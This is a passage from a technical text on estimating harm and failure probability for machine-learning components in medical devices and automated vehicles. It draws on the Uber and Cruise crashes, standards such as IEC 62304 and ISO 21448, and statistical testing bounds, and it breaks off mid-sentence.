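In the earlier example of 20,000 scans a year, P1 is 0.1%, the share of scans on which the model fails and staff overlook the failure. P2 is 10%, the share of those cases that injure a patient. Their product is 0.01%, or two injuries a year.

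The values of P1 and P2 depend on where the team places the hazardous situation in the chain of events. If the team defines it as "the physician receives a wrong result" instead of "nobody has noticed the wrong result", P1 is the model's failure rate of 1%, and P2 falls to 1% because it now includes the one-in-ten chance that the physician overlooks the error. The product is the same, but a team that took P1 from one definition and P2 from the other would count the physician's check twice or not at all.

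Different people can estimate the two parts. Developers can measure how often the model fails, and usability engineers can test how often users notice. P2 is mainly a medical question, because estimating it requires knowing how fast an untreated bleed grows and whether a later examination would reveal it in time. ISO's 2026 draft guidance on machine learning accordingly recommends that the risk team include people who know the clinical workflow and can judge what the results mean in practice.

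Studies of delayed diagnosis can help estimate P2, since a tumour grows in the same way whether a person or a model missed it. But they are a poor guide if the model tends to miss different tumours from those people miss. For example, if it mostly misses a fast-growing type, P2 is higher than the studies suggest.

Two studies that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe show that harmful outputs can be much more common than injuries. In 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, or about 4.6% of encounters. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system. P2 for serious short-term harm may therefore be low in such clinics.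 But the model also removed existing risks in some encounters, so benefits may have offset harms in the trial's average result, and 14 days is too short to detect harms that develop slowly.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the final seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

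| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between "other", vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and withheld braking for one second |
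| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The wrong label could have been harmless, since a car can brake for a bicycle as well as for a pedestrian. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane.

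At first there was plenty of time to correct the error. The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at 44.8 mph. It needed roughly 140 feet to stop within the braking limits that Uber had set. By the time the software detected the emergency, the car could no longer avoid a collision within those limits.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system still could not avoid a collision within the limits, so it did not brake as hard as it was allowed to. Harder braking could have made the impact less severe. The car struck the woman at 39 mph.

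Uber relied mainly on the operator to intervene in emergencies. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

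In a risk assessment, an attentive operator lowers the probability that a missed pedestrian leads to a collision, but not the severity of hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph. The severity rating should therefore be the same whether or not somebody sits behind the wheel. Harder braking can lower both the probability of a collision and its severity. After the crash, Uber changed the software to apply the maximum allowed braking even when braking cannot prevent a collision.

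### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

The most detailed account is Cruise (2024), a report that the company commissioned from a law firm and later filed. It includes a partly blacked-out technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, separately examined how Cruise's cars behaved near pedestrians.

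According to Exponent, the software misclassified the crash as a side collision. It was supposed to pull over out of traffic after a side collision, but after this crash it should have stayed where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have remained there, but the software did not accept the position because of an error in its map. The car began moving about a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The car finally stopped because a wheel was turning at a different rate from the others.

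The harm caused by confusing one kind of impact with another depends on the circumstances. After a scrape with another vehicle, the worst result might be a car parked at the kerb when it should have stayed in its lane. When a person was underneath the car, the same error caused further injury. Because pulling over was meant to make things safer, an analyst could easily have listed it as a risk control and never asked when it would be dangerous.

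Exponent and Koopman differ over the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, emphasises Exponent's calculation that the car could have avoided the woman by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car began braking only 0.25 seconds before impact. Both findings can be true because a computer can react faster than a person. Exponent and Koopman do not disagree in this way about the dragging, since Exponent also wrote that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

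### One fault in many places

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) lists 950 units of the driving system, 100% of them with the defect. Every copy of a software version contains the same fault, whereas a mechanical defect often affects only some of the parts in a batch.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If we assume for illustration that each car drives 50,000 miles a year, the 950 cars would have about 0.5 to 5 such collisions a year, and a fleet of 100,000 would have 50 to 500. The usual severity and occurrence scores would not show this difference, because severity describes the injury in one collision and an occurrence score expressed as a rate per mile or per scan does not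 depend on fleet size.

Injuries from a shared fault can also come close together. If a faulty update adds one harm per 10,000 scans, and 200 hospitals each run 100 scans a day, two more patients are harmed every day, and 60 by the time somebody discovers the fault a month later. Each hospital sees a case only about once every 100 days, so its staff may not notice a pattern. A second opinion also gives less protection if the second hospital uses the same model and the model repeats the mistake.

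A team can account for this by estimating both the severity of each injury and the total number of people a fault could injure before anyone finds and corrects it. Some industries already make similar estimates. Chemical plants, for example, may have to show how often they expect accidents that kill at least 10 or at least 100 people. One advantage of wide deployment is that a single correction, such as Cruise's software update, can reach every copy.

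### Harm without failure

The Uber system reported no sensor or system failures during its fatal trip, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car. Whether either system failed depends on how failure is defined. Cruise's recall filing describes a "defect" in the software that detects collisions. If a failure is any output that does not meet the requirements, mistaking the impact for a side collision was a failure, although the pullover worked as its designers intended.

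Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that a model's recommendations can be technically correct and still cause harm if they send more patients to specialists than the specialists can see. Urgent patients then wait longer. An FMEA can easily overlook such harm because it starts from the ways a part or step can fail.

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe four steps, which the Cruise collision can illustrate:

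1. The team defines the losses, such as injury to a pedestrian, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. Here the driving software commands the brakes and motor, sensors report on the surroundings, and remote staff can assist.
3. It goes through each command and asks when giving it, not giving it or giving it at the wrong time would be unsafe. Pulling over is unsafe when somebody is under the car.
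4. It looks for scenarios in which the unsafe command could occur. For example, the software may have lost track of a pedestrian just before the impact, or the car may move before remote staff have seen the video.

The third step of STPA can reveal the danger even if no part breaks. But STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, so a team that needs a probability of harm must get it another way.

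ISO 21448 addresses the same gap for road vehicles, under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function is inadequate for the situation or people misuse it in a foreseeable way. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find the unknown ones through analysis and testing. Koopman argues that safety work has to cover such functional insufficiencies as well as implementation defects, and uses the Cruise collision as an example, in which a pedestrian was under the car after another vehicle had hit her.

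Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as unfair allocation of resources. The participants described their current practices and gave their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. Rismani and colleagues concluded that either method could give assessments of these risks a useful structure, but that companies would struggle to fit them into the industry's fast pace of work.

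The interviews do not show which method finds more hazards, because nobody applied both to the same system and counted the results. The paper's description of FMEA also probably contains a mistake. It scores detection from least to most likely and treats a higher product of the scores as a higher risk, so a failure that is easier to detect would get a higher risk rating. The usual scale gives higher scores to failures that are harder to detect.

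### ISO/TS 24971-2:2026

In June 2026, ISO published a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. It provides guidance on the existing process but adds no new requirements. The final draft distinguishes the acceptance criteria for a model from the criteria for acceptable risk. A lesion detector could therefore meet its accuracy target and still pose an unacceptable risk in a workflow where nobody reviews its output.

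In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), NSF, a certification and consulting organisation, considers a table of examples the most useful part of the document it reviews. The table's 15 rows link hazards to foreseeable sequences of events, hazardous situations, harms and possible risk controls. They cover topics such as data quality, overfitting, bias and users' excessive trust in the output. A manufacturer can compare its own hazard analysis with the table to see whether it has left out a whole category.

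The specification also has a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support (level 0) to full autonomy with continuous learning (level 5), where the model keeps changing during use. The scale describes how much the device does without a person, not how severe the harm could be. A fully autonomous device that adjusts image brightness may do less harm than a purely advisory one that suggests drug doses.

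The specification excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF's stronger objection to this exclusion is that it leaves some cases unclear. If a device uses a language model only to choose from a fixed list of answers, for example, its manufacturer must decide whether the guidance applies and justify the decision. NSF also calls the exclusion self-contradictory on a strict reading, because such models meet the specification's definition of machine learning. This objection is weak, because a document may reasonably exclude part of a category that it defines.

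NSF's other main criticism is that the specification names risks without developing ways to quantify them. The specification mentions sample sizes, the reliability of expert labels and thresholds for detecting changes in the data, but leaves the methods to manufacturers. NSF accepts that this may be appropriate for such a document, but a manufacturer could follow every clause and still have no sound estimate of P1 or P2.

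### What adverse-event reports and recalls show

Reports of injuries and malfunctions from actual use may be a weak source for such estimates. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 of them to a set of 823 AI devices. Of these, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. The text of the two death reports did not indicate that the device was responsible.

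A few products account for most of the reports. Two of them, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, were the subject of 594 of the 943. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but this does not match their table, where the four largest product categories make up only 82%. Either way, we can infer little about AI devices in general from the totals. Babic and colleagues also warn against concluding that the most-reported products are less safe, since their manufacturers may report more diligently.

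Most reports on the microbe system concern misidentified organisms. Such an error may be harmless if the patient would have received the same antibiotic anyway, and life-threatening if not. The reports seldom contain enough information to tell which. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm and 4% near misses. This does not mean that 16% of failures cause harm, because people are more likely to report a failure that injured somebody, and a physician who never learns that the model missed a tumour can't report it. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm per scan without knowing how many times each device was used.

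Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%) by then. Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The most frequently reported problems with the recalled devices concerned usage (12 devices), software operation (11) and output (10).

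Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this comparison does not show that a study prevents recalls. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information about such studies had 1.39 times the recall rate, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no difference.

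A recall also does not necessarily mean that a model was wrong. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% of standalone software, and some of those recalls may have been unrelated to the model. A manufacturer may also recall a device before it has hurt anyone, while a model that misses tumours may stay on the market because nobody has linked the separate cases.

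## Whether a software failure can be given a probability

Calculating expected harm starts with the probability that a component fails, which engineers can measure for hardware. If a manufacturer runs 1,000 identical pumps for 1,000 hours each and five break down, the failure rate is about five per million hours, and the next batch will probably fail at a similar rate. Safety standards use the term "random" for failures like these, which result from wear, heat or flaws in the material and happen at unpredictable times.

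Software does not wear out. If a program calculates the wrong dose for patients over 150 kg, every copy will do so for every such patient until a programmer corrects the error. The term for this in standards is "systematic failure". The manufacturer learns no more from running 1,000 copies on the same inputs than from running one.

Trained models also fail systematically, although people often describe them as random. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes learned algorithms as fundamentally stochastic and classical ones as essentially deterministic. Training involves chance, but once the parameters are fixed, a lesion detector that misses a tumour on a scan will normally miss it again on the same scan. Language models that choose their words partly at random are an exception.

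### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Many standards set no failure rate for software and instead prescribe more rigorous development as the risk rises. In IEC 61508, each safety function's integrity level comes with a numerical reliability target. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that, oddly, the software is assigned the same level, but its developers only have to use the recommended methods and need not show that it meets the target. ISO 26262 works similarly for cars. In an excerpt that Salay and colleagues reproduce, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation (continuing with reduced functions after an error) from level C upwards, and independent parallel redundancy only at level D.

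The link between rigour and reliability is weak. In *What Is Software Assurance?*, Rushby counts 57 verification and validation objectives in the aviation standard DO-178B for software with a target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, 65 for 10⁻⁷ and 66 for 10⁻⁹. The number of objectives is a crude measure of rigour, but it is hard to see how going from 65 to 66 could make software a hundred times as reliable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that users of IEC 61508 still disagree about what reliability they can claim for software built with the recommended practices, and find little hard evidence that these practices work.

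Rigour makes more sense if its purpose is to produce software with no faults at all. Rushby splits the probability of failure accordingly:

probability of failure ≤ probability that the software is imperfect × probability that it fails if it is imperfect

Careful development and mathematical proof can lower the first factor, while testing provides evidence about the second. If each factor is one in 1,000, the probability of failure is at most one in a million. But for a typical trained model, the first factor is 1, because the model already makes errors in testing. Careful development may still produce a better model, but developers can show this only by measuring how often it fails.

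### The 100% assumption in IEC 62304

IEC 62304 governs how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. Its three safety classes, A to C, depend on how badly the software could hurt somebody. According to Johner Institute, manufacturers of class A software must document the requirements, the release and, since 2015, system tests. Class B adds the software architecture and further verification, and class C adds the detailed design.

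Under the 2006 edition, manufacturers had to assume that software which could cause a hazard had a 100% probability of malfunctioning. According to Johner Institute, many readers applied this assumption to every risk estimate. The 2015 amendment still sets the probability of a software failure at 1, but clarifies that this is only for choosing the safety class. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, confirmed that the assumption was never meant for judging whether a risk is acceptable.

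The assumption is reasonable for classification. Manufacturers choose the class early, when they have no test results. If they could lower the class by predicting few failures, they might avoid the work that prevents failures.

The same assumption gives absurd results in a risk estimate. The hospitals with 20,000 scans a year, whose staff catch 90% of failures, would expect 200 injuries instead of 2. Replacing a model that fails on 40% of scans with one that fails on 1% would not change the estimate.

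Some manufacturers set the probability of harm, as well as the probability of software failure, at 100%. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* corrects this with the example of software that chooses among five drugs, where drug A causes an allergic reaction in 1% of patients. If a failure always selects drug A, the probability of a reaction is 1%. If a failure selects a drug at random, the probability is 20% × 1% = 0.2%. A team that assumes the software will fail therefore still has to work out what it would do when it fails.

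The Johner Institute suggests that manufacturers can assume at most one failure per 100 uses for new software if they follow the standards and their tests run nearly all of the code. It does not derive this figure. The rule is also a poor guide for a trained model, because almost every input runs through the same code. Testing a tumour-detection model on a handful of scans could run nearly all of its code but reveal very little about which tumours it misses.

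### The second edition

The slides *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, by Christian Kaestner and Furlong, describe how the second edition may change this rule. Kaestner is a consultant who has worked on the standard since 2013, and is not the Kästner who wrote *Machine Learning in Production*. The probability that the software contains defects would be taken as 100%, but manufacturers could set the likelihood of failure lower if they can justify it. If they cannot quantify that likelihood, they should assume the highest level. Kaestner and Furlong warn that the wording may change and that the slides are not an official IEC presentation.

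Two levels of process rigour would replace the three classes. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), level I roughly corresponds to class A, and level II to classes B and C. According to Kaestner's slides, software can be level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. A justified estimate of the failure probability could therefore affect how much work the manufacturer has to do.

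The slides also use P1 more narrowly than usual, to mean only the probability that a defect leads to a failure, so P2 must include the probability that the physician misses the error.

The new wording suits trained models, which certainly have weaknesses but fail on only some inputs. However, the draft gives manufacturers little help in justifying a probability. BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software* covers health software with machine learning but excludes data quality and the validation of emergent AI behaviour, so manufacturers would have to get their evidence from work done under other standards.

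Sources disagree about when the edition will appear. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gave 12 August 2026 as the publication date, and a later version gives late 2026 or early 2027. Both say the final draft stage began in May 2026. But the project record in *IEC 62304 ED2*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS, lists another committee draft for 29 May 2026, and a committee draft comes well before the final draft.

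Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on the 2025 draft and was about to issue a second draft. It expects the final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, while IEC forecasts October 2028. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in October, still describes the edition as a draft. Kaestner recalls in Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that an earlier attempt stalled when the main parties could not agree, so delays would not be surprising. Until the new edition appears, the 2006 standard with its 2015 amendment remains the published version.

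### Khlaaf's objection

Some safety engineers object to using failure rates for software. In the position paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA and failure rates suit hardware because engineers know what each part should do and have records of how often it breaks. Software fails because of design flaws, such as two parts of a program wrongly accessing the same variable at the same time. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures, and adds that doing so would not help find the design flaws.

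FMEA examines a system part by part, so it can also miss emergent failures, which arise from how the parts interact. In Khlaaf's view, trained models add to the problem because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. Even rigorous development methods therefore cannot ensure that failures are rare.

Khlaaf rejects failure rates borrowed from hardware and would instead assess the whole system for a defined use, since a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in bad weather. But this assessment still requires a likelihood for each hazard. In one example, a language model's biased output harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in 1,000 and one in 10. Khlaaf gives no method for arriving at such a figure and calls the probability of AI failures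 an open problem.

### A probability over inputs

The claim that systematic failures cannot have a probability has a long-standing answer. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that "systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure, not when failures occur. A certain input will always trigger the fault, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive. The probability of failure on demand is therefore well defined even for a deterministic program:

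probability of failure on demand = sum of p(x) over all inputs x on which the component fails

Here p(x) is the probability that input x occurs in actual use. Suppose a model misreads every scan that shows a metal implant and reads all others correctly. If 1% of a hospital's scans show an implant, the model's probability of failure there is 1%. At an orthopaedic clinic where 30% of scans show one, it is 30%. A probability of failure therefore has no meaning unless the place of use is specified. Littlewood notes that the reliability of an operating system can also differ greatly from one site to another.

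This also explains why it makes sense to treat defects as certain and failures as uncertain. Littlewood reproduces data on faults in large IBM systems, sorted by how often each fault would cause a failure. In one product, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, while 0.7% would each cause one about every 19 months. If we add up the rates, that 0.7% accounts for roughly 42% of all failures and the rarest third for less than 1%. The number of defects is therefore a poor guide to the probability of failure.

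Engineers have applied such probabilities to critical software. The software-based protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and engineers tested it statistically after licensing. Rushby thinks testing can feasibly show probabilities down to about one in 10,000, but showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take 114,000 years. Many trained models are easier to test this way than conventional safety software, because a model that fails on 1% of scans produces plenty of failures to count.

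Salay and colleagues hold that trained models fail in the same way as other software. They argue that a fault in the training data, the network's structure or the learning algorithm can only raise the error rate, and conclude that the existing failure analysis in ISO 26262, including FMEA, also applies to trained models.

This is a good answer to the claim that model failures are too unusual for FMEA, but a team needs more than an error rate to fill in the analysis. A pedestrian detector that misses 1% of people in scattered single images may be harmless if it finds them again in the next image. A detector that misses every wheelchair user may have the same error rate and be far more dangerous. The team has to list these as separate failures, each with its own probability and severity.

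*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes putting the model's error rate directly into the safety calculation. Developers would measure the model's errors in controlled experiments and add a margin from statistical learning theory to get an upper bound on the true error rate at a chosen level of confidence. They would then work out how much these errors contribute to each hazard and compare the result with the highest tolerable rate. If the bound was too high, they would train the model on more data. Kaindl and Kramer argue that this could provide stronger evidence than manufacturers usually have for new conventional software.

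The proposal was not ready for use in 2020. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the available bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude above the measured errors. If the measured error is 1%, a bound two orders of magnitude higher is 100%, which holds for any network. The bounds also assume that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use. Adding many rare, dangerous cases to the training data, which Kaindl and Kramer also recommend, can break this assumption.

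### What the probability leaves out

Littlewood's argument shows that a failure probability is meaningful, but it does not help a team find hazards it has not thought of. Ladkin and Littlewood also make it a condition of statistical evaluation that every failure during the test is detected. If the experts who label a lesion detector's test scans overlook some of the same tumours as the model, the test counts those misses as correct. A failure probability also excludes harm from outputs that meet a flawed requirement.

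Conditions may also change after the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of future inputs must be identical to that in the operating records, not just similar. They describe software that stops doing its critical job when a rare combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. The combination never occurs in the records, so the software looks reliable until a new customer's data include it.

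A small difference matters more when the reliability target is stricter. If 0.1% of demands are new and the software fails on all of them, its probability of failure rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. This hardly matters for a model that already fails on 1% of scans, but it is a hundredfold increase for software that used to fail once in 100,000 demands. The greater danger for the model is a change that affects many inputs at once, such as a new scanner.

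Even developers do not always know everything their software depends on. In another case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Years of failure-free operation with GPS available would not have revealed the dependency.

Khlaaf's concern about interactions also remains. In the Tempe crash, for example, another part of the software discarded the woman's earlier movements whenever the classifier changed her label. The classifier's error rate would not have revealed this interaction, which is the kind that STPA is designed to find.

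Knowing each component's failure probability is not enough to calculate the whole system's either. Suppose two models check the same scans and each fails on 1% of them. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of scans, but if they fail on the same scans, both fail on 1%. Rushby warns against multiplying the two probabilities, because an input that causes one component to fail is often difficult for the other too.

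## Estimating a model's probability of failure

Engineers estimate a component's probability of failure on demand by running it on many inputs and counting the failures. If they count none, they can calculate an upper bound on the probability, but they can't conclude that it is zero, because a component that fails once in 10,000 demands will usually handle 1,000 without failing.

### The bound from failure-free testing

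Let p be the component's true probability of failure. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were p0 or higher, the chance of a test without failures would be at most (1 − p0)^n. Testers choose n so that this chance is at most 5%:

(1 − p0)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p0), which is about 3/p0

If a model succeeds on all of 299 test demands, assessors can state with 95% confidence that its probability of failure per demand is below 1 in 100. They need 2,995 demands without a failure for a bound of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

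The 95% describes the test method rather than any particular component. If a company tests many components that are all worse than p0, at most 5% of them will pass by luck, but every one that passes is still worse than p0. To estimate the probability that a particular component is good enough, an assessor also needs to know how plausible that was before the test.

A good component may well fail such a test. If the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 demands, a component that fails half as often, once in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to fail only about once in 580,000 demands. Testers who decide in advance to tolerate one failure need about 47,000 demands for the same bound. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for limiting both the chance of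 accepting a bad component and the chance of rejecting a good one. Limiting both chances to 5% takes about 315,000 demands if the good component fails once in 20,000 demands and the bad one fails once in 10,000.

If a model fails more often, testers can estimate its failure rate directly. They need about 9,600 test cases to measure an error rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, according to another of Wiesbrock's formulas.

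### What happens when the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that the demands are independent and occur as often as in actual use, that the labels are correct, and that the software does not change.

Successive demands are often too similar to count as independent. A car's camera that takes 25 images per second produces 30,000 in 20 minutes. If a detector made no mistakes on these images, a tester who counted each one as a demand would claim a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 after one short drive. But if the sun shone throughout, the drive provides no evidence about how the detector performs in rain. Counting drives, or separate encounters with pedestrians, gives a smaller but more realistic number of independent demands.

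Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that with even a slight doubt about independence, the lowest confidence that the evidence supports can rise at first as failure-free demands accumulate, then fall and eventually approach zero. This happens because an unreliable component that had stayed in favourable conditions would also produce a very long run without failures.

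Wrong labels can make a component look better or worse than it is. If the experts who label the test scans overlook half of the tumours that the model misses, 30,000 apparently correct outputs support a bound of only 1 in 5,000. In a test for very rare failures, label errors must be even rarer than the failures. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the testers will count about 30 failures in 30,000 scans even if the model is right every time.

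Sometimes nobody can observe the right answer. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, so their answer depends on the simulation.

A test result applies only to the version tested, so developers cannot simply carry it over to a retrained model. The inputs can also change while the software stays the same, which is one reason to monitor a model in use.

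### The operational profile

For trained models, the mix of test cases deserves particular attention because error rates differ so much between kinds of input. Suppose a lesion detector is wrong on 0.1% of easy scans and 5% of hard ones. If 10% of the test scans are hard, its measured error rate is:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

If 30% of a hospital's scans are hard, the same model has an error rate there of:

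0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.57%

The hospital sees almost three times as many errors as the test predicted, although nobody made a mistake in the test and the model has not changed.

If the testers know the hospital's operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs there, they can correct the estimate without running new tests. They weight each category's measured error rate by the category's frequency in use, as in the second calculation. Wiesbrock illustrates this reweighting with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, and another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock assumes four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%, and both testers could have calculated that figure by reweighting.

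Reweighting can't make up for a lack of test cases. If the lesion detector's test set had 1,000 scans, only 100 of them were hard, and the 5% error rate for hard scans is based on five failures. The true rate for hard scans could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%, so the detector's overall error rate at the hospital could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 3.5%. If the test set contains no scans of a particular kind, there is no measured error rate for that kind to weight.

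The categories also have to separate scans with different error rates. Suppose some hard scans show dense tissue, with an error rate of 2%, and the rest show metal implants, with an error rate of 20%. In the test set, five in six hard scans show dense tissue, which gives the average of 5%. If half of the hospital's hard scans show implants, the error rate on its hard scans is 11% and its overall rate is 3.37%. Testers who know only that 30% of the hospital's scans are hard would still calculate an overall rate of 1.57%.

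### Describing the conditions of use

Wiesbrock proposes that testers keep dividing input categories until the component is equally likely to fail on any input within a category. Wiesbrock concedes that testers cannot do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the categories as fine as possible.

A test of obstacle detection for driverless trains might have to cover types of track, signals, weather and people near the line, which produce too many combinations for anyone to assign each a probability by hand. Wiesbrock's method asks engineers for simpler information, such as how often it rains and how strongly temperature depends on the season. A program then calculates the probability of each combination and draws test cases according to these probabilities. Common combinations therefore appear in the test more often than rare ones, whereas the usual combinatorial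 testing includes both about equally often.

The profile's accuracy depends on these estimates, but customers and engineers can inspect them and compare them with statistics. A representative test also has few cases from rare but dangerous conditions, so testers may need to add more and reweight the results to correct for the added cases.

Even when a model's average probability of failure is correct, the probability for one group can be unacceptably high. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector is allowed to miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which roughly meets the requirement, even though the detector misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. The requirement therefore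 has to apply to each group separately.

CUBICS, the method by Herd and colleagues that gives each situation its own guarantee, also makes a separate estimate for each. They tested it with an object detector on a public collection of driving images. The detector found 65% of the people overall, about the same as in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. CUBICS adds one success and one failure to the counts for each situation, so it estimates the probability of finding a person in that fog as 6/24, or 25%.

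Herd and colleagues take the small number of observations as a reason for more testing or for restricting use in fog. But 22 observations are already enough to show a problem, because if they were independent, a detector that finds 65% of people would hardly ever find so few. However, several of the 22 people may appear in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker.

Separate estimates depend on assigning each observation to the right situation. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-daylight observations into other situations and found that even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. Mistakenly assigning 1% of the clear-daylight observations, about 42 people, to fog at dawn doubles the estimate there from 25% to about 50%. Herd and colleagues conclude that such mistakes mainly make the method less informative rather than producing false confidence, but a doubled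 estimate in the most dangerous situation could lead a manufacturer to allow driving there.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Test results are rarely the only evidence about a component. Bayesian inference can also take into account other evidence, such as a careful development process or the good performance of earlier versions. The assessor begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible value of p before the test, then updates it with the results. Failure-free demands shift belief towards low values of p, because a component with a high p would probably have failed by then.

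The difficulty is choosing the prior. A common choice is the uniform prior, under which p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After n failure-free demands, the probability that the next m demands will also succeed is then:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With a uniform prior and n = 4,602 failure-free demands, the probability of no failures is 99% over the next 46 demands, 90% over the next 500 and 82% over the next 1,000. The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks, because it implies a 50% chance, before any testing, that the component fails on more than half of all demands, which few assessors believe.

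In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports. Many different priors fit such a partial statement, and the assessor uses the one that is least favourable to the claim. For example, suppose the evidence justifies 90% confidence that p is at most 1 in 100,000, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior places the 90% exactly at 1 in 100,000, the worst value it allows. It places the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where the claim is false but a failure-free test is still as likely as possible. After n failure-free demands, the confidence in the claim is:

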